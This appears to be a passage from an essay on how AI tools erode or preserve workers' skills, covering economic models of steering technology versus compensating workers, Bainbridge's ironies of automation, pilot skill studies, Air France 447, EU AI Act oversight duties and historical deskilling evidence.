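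Sometimes the people who benefit from an AI tool have much more at stake than the worker who uses it. Appiah cites the study of endoscopists, whose unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points after three months of working with AI. He contrasts this with pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%. He says doctors would be irresponsible to refuse the collaboration out of pride if it saves lives.

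He is probably right, but the two figures are on different scales. Suppose doctors found growths in 30 of every 100 patients before the AI. A 20% improvement would raise that to 36, and a six-point fall would leave 24 whenever the AI was off. The hospital would then find more growths overall only if the AI ran in more than half of its procedures. The result would be worse if doctors' declining skill also reduced what they found with the AI on. A hospital with a reliable system should probably still accept the trade, but a clinic that has the detector only two days a week should not.

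Appiah thinks some losses of skill are unacceptable. He calls a loss "erosive" when people's basic abilities waste away with no compensating gain, as with a pilot who has supervised the autopilot for thousands of hours and freezes when it fails. He recommends regular drills and keeping the skill alive in a few people. The US Naval Academy, worried that an enemy might jam satellite navigation, went back to teaching basic navigation by the stars, although most sailors will never need it. Appiah worries most about "constitutive" loss, the decline of judgment, imagination and empathy. He regards these as daily practices that make people human, so keeping a few experts in reserve would not help.

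His categories do not sort tools neatly, because one tool can cause several kinds of loss. A program that drafts a social worker's case notes removes drudgery if the notes are mere paperwork, but it weakens her judgment if writing them is how she works out what is wrong in a family. An employer would have to know the job well to tell the difference, since the hours saved would look the same.

### Paying people instead of steering tools

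Some losses of skill cost workers a good deal of money. Economists' standard answer is to produce as much as possible and then compensate the losers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models how this could work. In the model, AI raises the wages of workers it complements and lowers the wages of those it substitutes for, but total output grows. A government can therefore tax the first group and subsidise the second until everyone is better off. The tax doesn't reduce output because people in the model work the same amount whatever they take home.

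Korinek and Stiglitz worked out when this answer holds. They write total output as F(ℓ; A), where ℓ is the available labour and capital and A is the choice of technology. An imaginary planner wants to make people as well off as possible, with some chosen weight on each person. If she can move money between people at no cost, she first chooses the A that maximizes F and then divides the output as she thinks best, because a less productive tool would leave her less to divide.

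Now suppose that she cannot move money at all. People live on what they earn, so she can help poorer workers only by choosing technology that raises demand for their labour. She changes the technology until a further small change would bring no overall benefit:

Σ θᵢ · u′(cᵢ) · Δyᵢ = 0

Here Δyᵢ is the effect of that small change on person i's earnings, u′(cᵢ) is the benefit that person gets from one more dollar, and θᵢ is the planner's weight on that person. With equal weights, a dollar gained by a cleaner usually counts for more than a dollar lost by a rich shareholder, so the planner will accept a somewhat less productive technology if it raises cleaners' pay.

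Korinek and Stiglitz say that real governments are somewhere in between. In a later version of their paper (2025), they add a cost of making transfers. If transferring one more dollar wastes nothing, the planner still maximises output, but if it wastes something, she gives up some output to make earnings more equal. In the current version (2026), they conclude that the less efficient the safety net is, the more valuable it is to steer technology.

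Whether the more productive tool is better for everyone depends on how much money is lost in transfers from owners to workers. Suppose one tool produces $120, with $90 going to owners and $30 to workers, while another produces $110, with $60 for owners and $50 for workers. If transfers lose nothing, the first tool is better for both groups, because a $25 payment leaves owners with $65 and workers with $55. But if 40% of each dollar is lost to administration, avoidance and reduced effort, raising workers to $50 costs owners about $33. That leaves owners with less than $57, so the second tool is better for them and no worse for workers. The second tool has this advantage whenever more than a third of each dollar is lost.

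Politics may be a larger obstacle than administration. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that very large transfers could be hard to sustain politically. An airline that buys the Automator cannot tax the passengers who benefit, and its mechanics get compensation only if a legislature votes for it and later ones do not repeal it.

Transfers also cannot replace the non-monetary goods that Gheaus and Herzog find in work. In the 2021 version, Korinek and Stiglitz find that firms give too little weight to meaning, identity and social contact at work, because the market does not price them efficiently. A planner would take them into account, and give them more weight as workers' incomes rose. The case for compensation is therefore strongest for people who regard work mainly as a source of income.

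### If AI soon does most of the work

Even people who value skill might stop investing in it if AI were about to do nearly every task better. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If these forecasts are right, a junior analyst who spends 2027 learning to work without AI may be preparing for a job that is about to disappear.

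Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they call for one. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

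The group's earlier forecasts have missed in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, which they later raised to roughly 75%. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up research by more than their scenario had predicted for that date. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

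If the forecast is wrong by several years, employers that stopped training people will still need skilled workers. Air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics take years to train, so a shortage would last long after employers noticed the mistake. Acemoglu and colleagues object that people can use the expected arrival of human-level AI to dismiss almost any long-term investment, and they would prepare for several possible futures instead. In February 2026 they also called such AI distant, a claim that is much harder to defend now. But their advice doesn't depend on that claim, because a 35–65% chance still leaves the outcome very uncertain.

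If the forecast is right, it supports redistribution more than inaction. In the 2026 version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology towards workers becomes more valuable as progress begins to devalue labour, but less valuable beyond a certain point. Once human work earns very little whichever tool employers choose, changing the tool cannot raise incomes much, and policy has to rely on transfers. In the INET article, Korinek argues for steering AI towards helping workers now, partly to allow time to build the institutions needed for those transfers. A government that expected full automation in 2027 would have very little time to build them.

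The argument from speed is also stronger against some investments in skill than others. It is a serious reason to hesitate before starting ten years of training for an office profession. It is weaker for aircraft mechanics, whose largely physical work falls outside a forecast about white-collar jobs. It hardly applies to an endoscopist who works without the detector one morning a month, because that takes little time and keeps the skill available for as long as patients need it.

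## The case for keeping only the skills that oversight needs

The middle position is that employers should preserve the skills people need to catch a machine's errors or take over when it fails, and let the rest go. An endoscopist who works without the detector one morning a month is already doing this. A mechanic who uses the AMT Assistant would have to stay good enough at diagnosis to notice a bad recommendation, but could forget how to fill in the paperwork. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that human work should shift towards specifying what is wanted, checking results and overseeing the system.

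Someone can hold this position without a theory of good work or a forecast of wages. Even a person who cares only about cheap, safe flights wants a pilot who can cope when the autopilot disconnects. But overseeing a machine may take much more skill than it seems to, in which case there would be many skills to keep, and keeping them would be expensive.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and usually has to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

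Taking over from automation requires practice that the operator no longer gets. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent long enough watching the automation may control the plant like a novice. The operator is also likely to take over when conditions are abnormal and the job demands more skill than usual.

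Operators also need to understand the plant well enough to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. They develop this understanding by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand. Later supervisors would not have that experience. Berzin and Topol named this problem "never-skilling" four decades later.

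Even a skilled operator has to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Asking the operator only to watch does not solve the problem. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

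Bainbridge's most serious objection is that companies give operators "an impossible task" when they ask them to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. Operators cannot repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If their judgment was too poor to make the decision, there is little reason to trust it to approve the computer's.

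Her objection is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could not have written a program may still see that it crashes. The objection is most convincing where nobody can test the result until it is too late, as when a system advises a hospital to send a patient home.

The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office work in which AI agents act and a person monitors them. Some parts carry over better than others. A lawyer who reviews an agent's draft contracts is actively reading rather than watching a motionless dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply. But her knowledge of contracts may still fade if she never drafts one. And when an agent hands her a day's work, she has not followed the choices behind it, much like an operator suddenly called to the controls.

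Oversight can also reduce output directly. Bainbridge wrote that if operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

### Which flying skills fade

Airlines have decades of experience with skilled people who supervise automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from American carriers in a simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The experimenters took away different kinds of automation and graded the pilots' performance.

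The pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand, though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flight controls off. When they flew arrivals that way, they strayed substantially off course on one of 48 assignments. They missed their assigned speed seven times in 48, compared with four with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

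The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues switched off the flight management computer, which follows the planned route, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons instead. All 16 had trained in this method, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use it. But seven misplaced the point where a pilot should give up on landing if the runway isn't visible. Three flew below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six failed to take the published heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot has to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which is "flat-out intellectual work".

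The experimenters then created instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify them. Every pilot noticed a problem with the altimeter, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off. (In a stall, the wings lose lift.) Half of the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, but the others had between four and 13.

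Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots keep their skills by following the flight closely while the computer navigates, and that others lose theirs by letting their attention drift. This is plausible, but the same correlations would appear if some pilots were more attentive by nature or less tired that day.

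The study is also limited because it tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft. It shows what these pilots could not do, but not how much their skills had declined. A 1971 experiment helps fill this gap. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills lasted well, while memory for procedures and awareness of position deteriorated. If the same is true of other work, office workers' skills are more like the ones that deteriorated.

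### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots were at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely, and it then stalled. French investigators concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling and probably never realised that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. The false readings lasted about a minute at most, and the engines and controls worked normally throughout.

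The investigators found that the copilots had received no in-flight training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. People often cite the accident as proof that automation erodes skill, but the copilots may never have had the skill they needed. The cockpit also made the problem harder to diagnose. It displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed became very low, even if the aircraft was still stalled.

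The most important finding for the middle position is that the people who planned for this failure correctly identified a fallback skill, but nobody made sure that pilots had it. The planners knew that the probes could ice up, and their safety model assumed that a crew would keep control of the aircraft, diagnose the fault quickly and apply the right procedure.

### How regulators responded

Aviation law already required some practice. Casner and colleagues note that American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly in good visibility without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which is mentally harder. Those limits do not affect a pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on.

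The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addressed that problem in a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013). The FAA cited a recent rise in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, and to emphasise manual flying in training. But the alert was only advice, and it set no minimum number of hours of manual flying. It also suggested practising outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation, so pilots would still need a simulator to prepare for what happened to Air France 447 in cruise.

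The FAA issued fuller guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), in November 2022. Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022) reported that the draft recommended more opportunities for manual flying because the FAA saw persistent weaknesses in how crews managed automation. The final version also covers how pilots should monitor the aircraft, which fits the finding that mental skills were the ones at risk. It too consists of guidance and recommended practices.

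No well-known study has measured whether either document has made pilots better at flying without automation. Accident rates would be a poor test, because accidents are rare and aircraft and training have changed in many other ways. A better test would be to repeat Casner and colleagues' simulator exercises at airlines with different policies on manual flying. Until someone does that, aviation is good evidence that regulators can take fallback skills seriously, but not that encouraging practice preserves those skills.

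### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking.

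Automation bias and loss of skill are separate problems, but either can let an error through. A skilled nurse may approve a wrong alert because the system is usually right and she is busy. A nurse who has lost the skill may examine the same alert carefully and still not see that it is wrong. A reminder about automation bias might help the first nurse but not the second. Distrusting automation as a rule is also unsafe. In the altimeter test, the pilots who drifted off their altitude had disregarded an automatic guide and followed the faulty instrument.

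Wood and Rebera list several reasons why a person formally in charge of a system may be unable to intervene. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to watch every step, or may be too slow, as anyone would be in high-frequency trading. In Wood and Rebera's example of oversight that works, security software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard looks at the video and sees that he has no weapon. The guard's check is easy because it uses ordinary eyesight, which the software has not weakened. A radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan, however, depends on a skill that the AI may be replacing.

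The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The authority requirement matters for cases like that of Melissa Beebe, the nurse who needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. But a hospital covered by the rule could presumably comply by making the doctor the overseer, so the Act does not guarantee discretion to the worker who sees the error first.

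None of this applies yet, because lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the summer of 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared.

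Neither article mentions keeping overseers in practice, but there is a good argument that the duty implies it. Article 26 says that overseers must "have" the necessary competence, which most naturally means while they are overseeing, not just when they were hired. If spotting an anomaly takes a skill that fades within months, an employer who provides no practice will eventually have an overseer who lacks that skill.

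An employer could reply that "competence" means knowing how to operate the AI system, not being able to do the job without it. Article 26 also leaves employers free to organise their own resources. The same amendments weakened a general duty to promote AI literacy among staff. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), employers must still take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. The rule for assigned overseers is stricter because they must actually have the competence. On balance, the stronger reading is that overseers need whatever skill their checks require, though no court has had to decide this.

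Even on that reading, the Act protects the overseer's role and not the person in it. If an overseer's skills have faded, the company could replace her with someone recently trained. That works only while people can still learn the job somewhere without the AI.

### Which skills, and who chooses them?

Someone has to list the skills worth keeping, and Casner and colleagues' results show how easily that list could go wrong. An airline might reasonably have called beacon navigation obsolete, or tested whether pilots could still tune the equipment and found that nearly all could. Either way, it would have missed the skill that had weakened, keeping a mental picture of the flight. Pilots had used that skill in the old task without anyone needing to list it separately.

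The developer knows most about how the system is likely to fail, and experienced workers know what they notice when something is wrong. The employer pays for workers to practice the skills being preserved, so it may be tempted to keep the list of skills short, especially if patients or passengers would bear most of the harm from a failure. These are reasons to involve all three in choosing the skills, and to have a regulator check the list where lives are at stake. The check should include testing workers with the AI switched off, since Air France 447 showed the danger of assuming that workers have a skill because it is on the list.

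Simulators can help people keep skills they rarely use, but Bainbridge preferred to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and to use simulators where that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Simulators also can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies for solving problems, not just responses to known emergencies.

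Casner and colleagues found some support for her warning. Seven of their 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but those seven did no better than the others on any of the three instrument faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those but not to investigate unfamiliar ones. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the researchers still recommend more practice, including on computer-based simulators.

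Office work may be easier to simulate than flying. A bank could give loan officers old applications whose outcomes it already knows, mix in some unusual ones, and ask them to decide without the AI. The exercise needs no expensive simulator, but it takes working time and is much better at maintaining a skill than at creating one. Casner and colleagues caution that their reassuring results about aircraft handling hold only if pilots mastered it first. A bank that wants competent overseers in 2040 must therefore let some beginners do work that an AI could do faster, perhaps for years.

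### Protection for some occupations

The middle position offers little to people whose mistakes do little harm. Bainbridge thought that a process that is simple and inexpensive to shut down should shut down automatically when it fails, without waiting for a skilled operator. An online shop can likewise shut down a faulty chatbot and answer customers the next day. A policy about oversight would not help the Boston bakers, or most translators and screenwriters.

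The need for skilled oversight extends beyond cockpits and hospitals. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control among the high-risk areas. A recruiter who oversees software that rejects job applicants may therefore have to be competent to overrule it. That seems right, because a wrongly rejected applicant can lose a great deal, even though no lives are at risk.

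Workers in protected occupations may not like the jobs that remain. Bainbridge described monitoring without real skill as "very boring but very responsible". Regular practice would prepare overseers for that responsibility, but they might still spend most of the day waiting. An employer could also decide it needs only a few overseers. If six of a hospital's 30 endoscopists can cover for a broken detector, this position gives no reason to maintain the other 24 doctors' skills, unless each doctor has to catch the detector's errors during ordinary procedures.

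This position becomes harder to defend as AI improves. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. An employer would pay more each year to prepare for something that happened less often, and at some point it might be safer to spend the money on another machine. Bainbridge thought that failures lasting only seconds required a reliable automatic response, and Wood and Rebera accept that a machine may sometimes be a suitable overseer. If a second computer caught the autopilot's errors more reliably than any pilot could, and could also land the plane, there would be no case for preserving pilots' skills for oversight. Pilots who valued flying for its own sake, or for the pay it brought, would lose as much as if nobody had tried to preserve their skills.

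## What past automation did to workers' skill

Employers have more reason to preserve skill if machines reliably make workers' knowledge worthless than if new skilled work usually replaces the old. People have drawn both conclusions from the same history, as Adam Smith did in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Early in the book he credited the division of labour with making workers more dexterous, but he later wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations generally becomes about as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be.

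### Braverman's thesis and its rival

The best-known modern pessimist is Braverman, a former coppersmith, pipefitter and steelworker. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that employers deliberately reduce the skill in jobs by separating conception (working out what to do and how) from execution (doing it).

Braverman took much of his evidence from Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who promoted "scientific management" around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to collect what craftsmen knew, turn it into rules and plan each worker's task at least a day ahead, usually with written instructions on the method and the time allowed. Braverman saw two motives. One was control, because workers who alone know how to do a job can also decide how fast to do it. The other was cost. Charles Babbage had explained in 1832 that splitting up a job lets an employer pay for skill only where it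 is needed. For example, a ten-hour job might include only two hours of difficult work. If a craftsman costs $30 an hour and a labourer $15, a craftsman who does the whole job costs $300. Giving the eight easier hours to the labourer cuts the bill to $180. Taylor openly wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when nearly every machine was run by "men who are of smaller calibre and attainments ...".

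Machinery helps employers make this separation because an engineer can decide how to do the work before the operator arrives. Braverman thought computer-controlled machine tools had this effect. He thought much of the skill moved to an office rather than disappearing, with planners keeping a paper replica of everything that happened on the shop floor. He conceded that the effect on the working population as a whole was harder to judge, because technical and administrative jobs were multiplying and people were moving into new industries.

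Taylor's defence resembles Appiah's account of the Boston bakery. He argued that a planning office lets a labourer do much of what only a machinist could do before, for better wages than the labourer used to earn. He complained that people who pity the machinist forget the labourer, and added that the machinist could move up to harder work or become a foreman.

When Braverman wrote, the usual view among social scientists was much closer to Taylor's. In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), Clark Kerr, John Dunlop and their co-authors argued that new technology requires rising levels of skill and responsibility. Economists make a narrower claim, that machines and skilled workers are complements, so an employer who buys more machinery needs more skilled people relative to unskilled ones. Katz and Margo consider this well established for the twentieth century in *Technical Change and the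 Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (2014). Braverman's critics have since accused him of neglecting the new skills that technology creates. Even *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024), a retrospective that calls his book the foundation of a field, concludes that researchers should build on his work rather than return to it.

These views could both be right, because Braverman was mainly describing what happens to people in jobs that employers reorganise, while Kerr and Dunlop were describing an entire industrial society.

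### The same goods made by hand and by machine

In the early 1890s the US Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor to investigate how machinery affected production. His agents visited factories that used the most modern methods. For each of several hundred precisely defined products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calf lace shoes, they listed every operation, who performed it and how long it took. Then they looked for someone who still made the same thing by hand, or who remembered doing so, and matched the operations in the two methods. The results, published in 1899 as the Hand and Machine Labor study, fill almost 1,600 pages.

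Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, analysed 550 of these products and 4,398 matched operations. They sorted workers into skill groups by job title and found that semi-skilled and unskilled workers did a larger share of the work in the factory than in the hand shop for about 36% of operations. In most of these operations, a craftsman did all the work in the hand shop and a less skilled worker did all of it in the factory. On average, skilled manual workers' share of the time fell from 43% to 12%.

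Steam power does not fully explain the decline in skilled work. About 45% of the factory operations used no powered machinery, and skilled workers' share of the time fell there too, from 42% to 18%.

Owners chose where to install powered machinery, presumably where it paid best, and those operations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Simply comparing operations with and without it could therefore mislead about how much the machinery contributed. Atack and colleagues instead used an instrumental variable, which here meant a predictor of mechanisation that did not depend on the owners' choices. They built it from the descriptions of the operations, which usually began with a word ending in "-ing", such as cutting, stitching or overseeing. They gave only the list of these words to a team member who knew the history of technology. Without consulting the 1899 study, that person marked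 the actions that it was technically feasible to mechanise anywhere in the world by the end of the century. Cutting and stitching qualified, while overseeing and finishing did not. Atack and colleagues then estimated the effect of powered machinery using only the differences in its use that these marks could predict.

By this estimate, adding power to an operation made deskilling about 10 percentage points more likely. Because 55% of the factory operations used power, power accounts for five to six of the 36 points, or about 16% of the deskilling. The estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% confidence range would raise that share to only about 27%.

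The method works only if the kind of action affected skill solely through mechanisation, which is doubtful. Stitching may be easier than finishing for a newcomer to learn even with hand tools, in which case 16% is too high. The figure could also be too low, because the calculation compares operations within the same product and so misses any effect that a steam engine in one part of a factory had on how the owner organised the rest.

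The organisation of work seems to have mattered more than powered machinery. The average worker performed 49% of the operations that went into a product in the hand shops, compared with 9% in the factories. When Atack and colleagues compared products within the same industry, this difference accounted for about 45% of the deskilling and powered machinery for only 8%. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect, because they had nothing like the list of "-ing" words to isolate the effect of the division of labour. They think better transport was an important reason for that division. A shoemaker who serves one village doesn't have enough work for a dozen specialists, but a factory that sells across the country does.

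These findings support part of Braverman's thesis. Employers did replace craftsmen by splitting up their work, often without steam power. But Atack and colleagues attribute this to larger markets, not a struggle over who controls the shop floor. Their data cannot settle the matter, because an owner who wanted obedient workers might have hired the same people as one who only wanted cheap shoes.

The 36% figure probably exaggerates what happened in manufacturing as a whole, since the government's agents deliberately compared the most advanced factories with the most old-fashioned shops. It also relies on job titles, and the most common one, "machine hand", counts as semi-skilled however difficult the machine was to run. Job titles also can't show whether workers lost skills they once had. A shoemaker who took a factory job might have been able to make a whole shoe for the rest of his life,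 while the young operative beside him had probably never learned how, which is closer to what Berzin and Topol call never-skilling.

The comparison leaves out some of the evidence most favourable to the rival view. Atack and colleagues had to exclude operations that existed only in the factory, because no hand operation matched them. The agents had also timed production work, so office planners, bookkeepers and managers hardly appear.

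### Fewer artisans in factories, more skilled work elsewhere

Katz and Margo looked for those people in census records. They estimated the share of American workers in each broad occupational group between 1850 and 1910, counting child workers and, before emancipation, slaves.

| Share of workers | Manufacturing, 1850 | Manufacturing, 1910 | Whole economy, 1850 | Whole economy, 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
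| White-collar | 3.1% | 11.9% | 6.9% | 19.7% |
| Skilled manual (artisans) | 39.4% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | – | – | 23.9% | 16.6% |
| Less skilled, including farm labourers | 57.5% | 65.4% | 57.5% | 51.8% |

Within manufacturing, artisans' share of jobs fell, while the shares held by less skilled workers (machine operatives and labourers) and by office staff rose. Katz and Margo call this "hollowing out". In the economy as a whole, artisans' share barely changed, the share of less skilled work fell and the white-collar share nearly tripled.

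Artisans' share of manufacturing jobs could fall so much while their share of all jobs held steady because manufacturing itself was growing. Suppose that manufacturing employs 150 of every 1,000 workers and that 40% of them are artisans, which makes 60. If manufacturing later employs 250 of every 1,000 and only 24% of them are artisans, there are still 60. Construction also employed many artisans, because growing cities needed carpenters, masons and other building workers.

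Less skilled work shrank as a share of the workforce only because farm labourers fell from 29% to 14%. Operatives, labourers and service workers outside farming rose from 29% to 38%. The upgrading therefore depends on classing farm labourers as low-skilled. A farm hand who had looked after animals, mended fences and brought in a harvest might have felt that his work became less skilled when he began spending ten hours a day on one part of a shoe.

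Braverman would also have objected to the top row of the table, because he did not regard most office work as skilled. In a talk printed with a later edition of his book, he estimated that at least three-quarters of American clerical workers in 1971 earned too little to keep a family of four out of poverty. His objection to counting every clerk as an expert is reasonable. But even without clerical and sales staff, the share of professional, technical and managerial workers rose from 5.4% in 1850 to 10.2% in 1910.

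Pay records also suggest that employers' demand for educated workers grew, not just the supply. Katz and Margo used the payrolls of army forts, which hired civilians at close to local wages. Clerks there earned 1.9 times as much as common labourers in the 1820s and 2.2 times as much in the 1870s. If schools had simply produced more clerks, that gap should have narrowed. Artisans' pay advantage over labourers was about the same at the end of the period as at the beginning.

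The rival view fits most of the twentieth century even better. Electric power removed many unskilled jobs hauling materials around plants, and Katz and Margo report that it increased demand for workers with formal schooling, even on the factory floor. Professional, technical and managerial jobs grew from 12% of American employment in 1920 to 39% in 2010.

A shoemaker in 1870 could still have lost out. The census tables show how many people held each kind of job, but they do not track individuals from one job to the next. The artisans' share could stay at 12% while shoemakers became labourers and farmers' sons became carpenters. Knowing how to make shoes is not much use for building a roof, and the new office jobs required schooling that many craftsmen had never had.

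### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Computers provide a more recent test, with better data. David Autor, who also co-wrote the paper on pro-worker AI, and the computer scientist Neil Thompson studied data on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. In *Expertise* (2025), they argue that the effect on pay depends on whether a machine takes over the parts of a job that need the most expertise or the least, not just on how much of the job it takes over.

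They reason that a job is a bundle of tasks, and a worker must be able to do every task the machine leaves behind. Pay rises when software does the easy parts, because the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people are qualified for it. If software does the hard parts instead, almost anyone can do the rest, so more people enter the occupation and pay falls.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a great deal of routine work that computers could take over. Computers could record transactions and reconcile bank statements, which left accounting clerks with more of the problems that take training to solve. Inventory clerks were left with counting, weighing and shelving, because computers could also calculate prices and compile inventories, which had been among their more demanding tasks.

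| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' inflation-adjusted pay rose by 39%, while almost a third of their jobs disappeared. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, and their pay fell by 13%. Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 they earned almost $6 an hour less.

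To find out whether other occupations followed the same pattern, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by scoring the words in official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018, rather than relying on their own opinion of each job. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary reading and usually appears in one subject. "Elasticity", for example, nearly always has to do with economics, whereas "pernicious" is also rare but could appear in any subject. One of the method's obvious flaws is that managers score too low, because the descriptions of their work are full of vague phrases such as "prepare plans". But the scores predict pay, even among workers with similar education. When the expertise in an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations.

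That could be a coincidence if, say, growing industries both paid more and added harder tasks. So Autor and Thompson looked separately at routine tasks, which computers do best and which made up two-thirds of the tasks that vanished. They calculated how much expertise each occupation would have lost or gained if all its routine tasks from 1977 had disappeared. Pay fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it.

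The evidence on employment is weaker. In the test based on routine tasks, Autor and Thompson find the predicted effect on the number of jobs only after they drop four occupations, including telephone operators, in which employment collapsed. These occupations fit the theory poorly because it assumes that machines always leave some tasks for people. They also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because each clerk could do more and businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

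Their explanation is still more useful than Braverman's or Kerr and Dunlop's for judging a particular tool, because it predicts when each of those views will be right. The Aviation Maintenance Automator would probably reduce the skill in mechanics' jobs, as computers did for inventory clerks, because it takes over diagnosis and leaves mechanics the manual repairs. Software that only filled in a mechanic's paperwork would have the opposite effect.

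The accounting clerks' outcome also has a drawback. Thompson says in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* that a company can often manage this kind of change by not replacing people who leave. This protects current clerks' jobs but leaves fewer openings for beginners, who may also have used the simple tasks to learn the difficult ones.

### Taxi drivers and the trouble with averages

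Thompson gives taxi driving as an example of a job that lost its expert part, because satellite navigation replaced drivers' knowledge of local streets. He describes the result as "lower wages, but many more drivers", which matches the American figures that Acemoglu and colleagues report for 2000 to 2018. Navigation was probably not the only cause, since ride-hailing apps spread in the same period and changed how drivers found passengers as well as routes.

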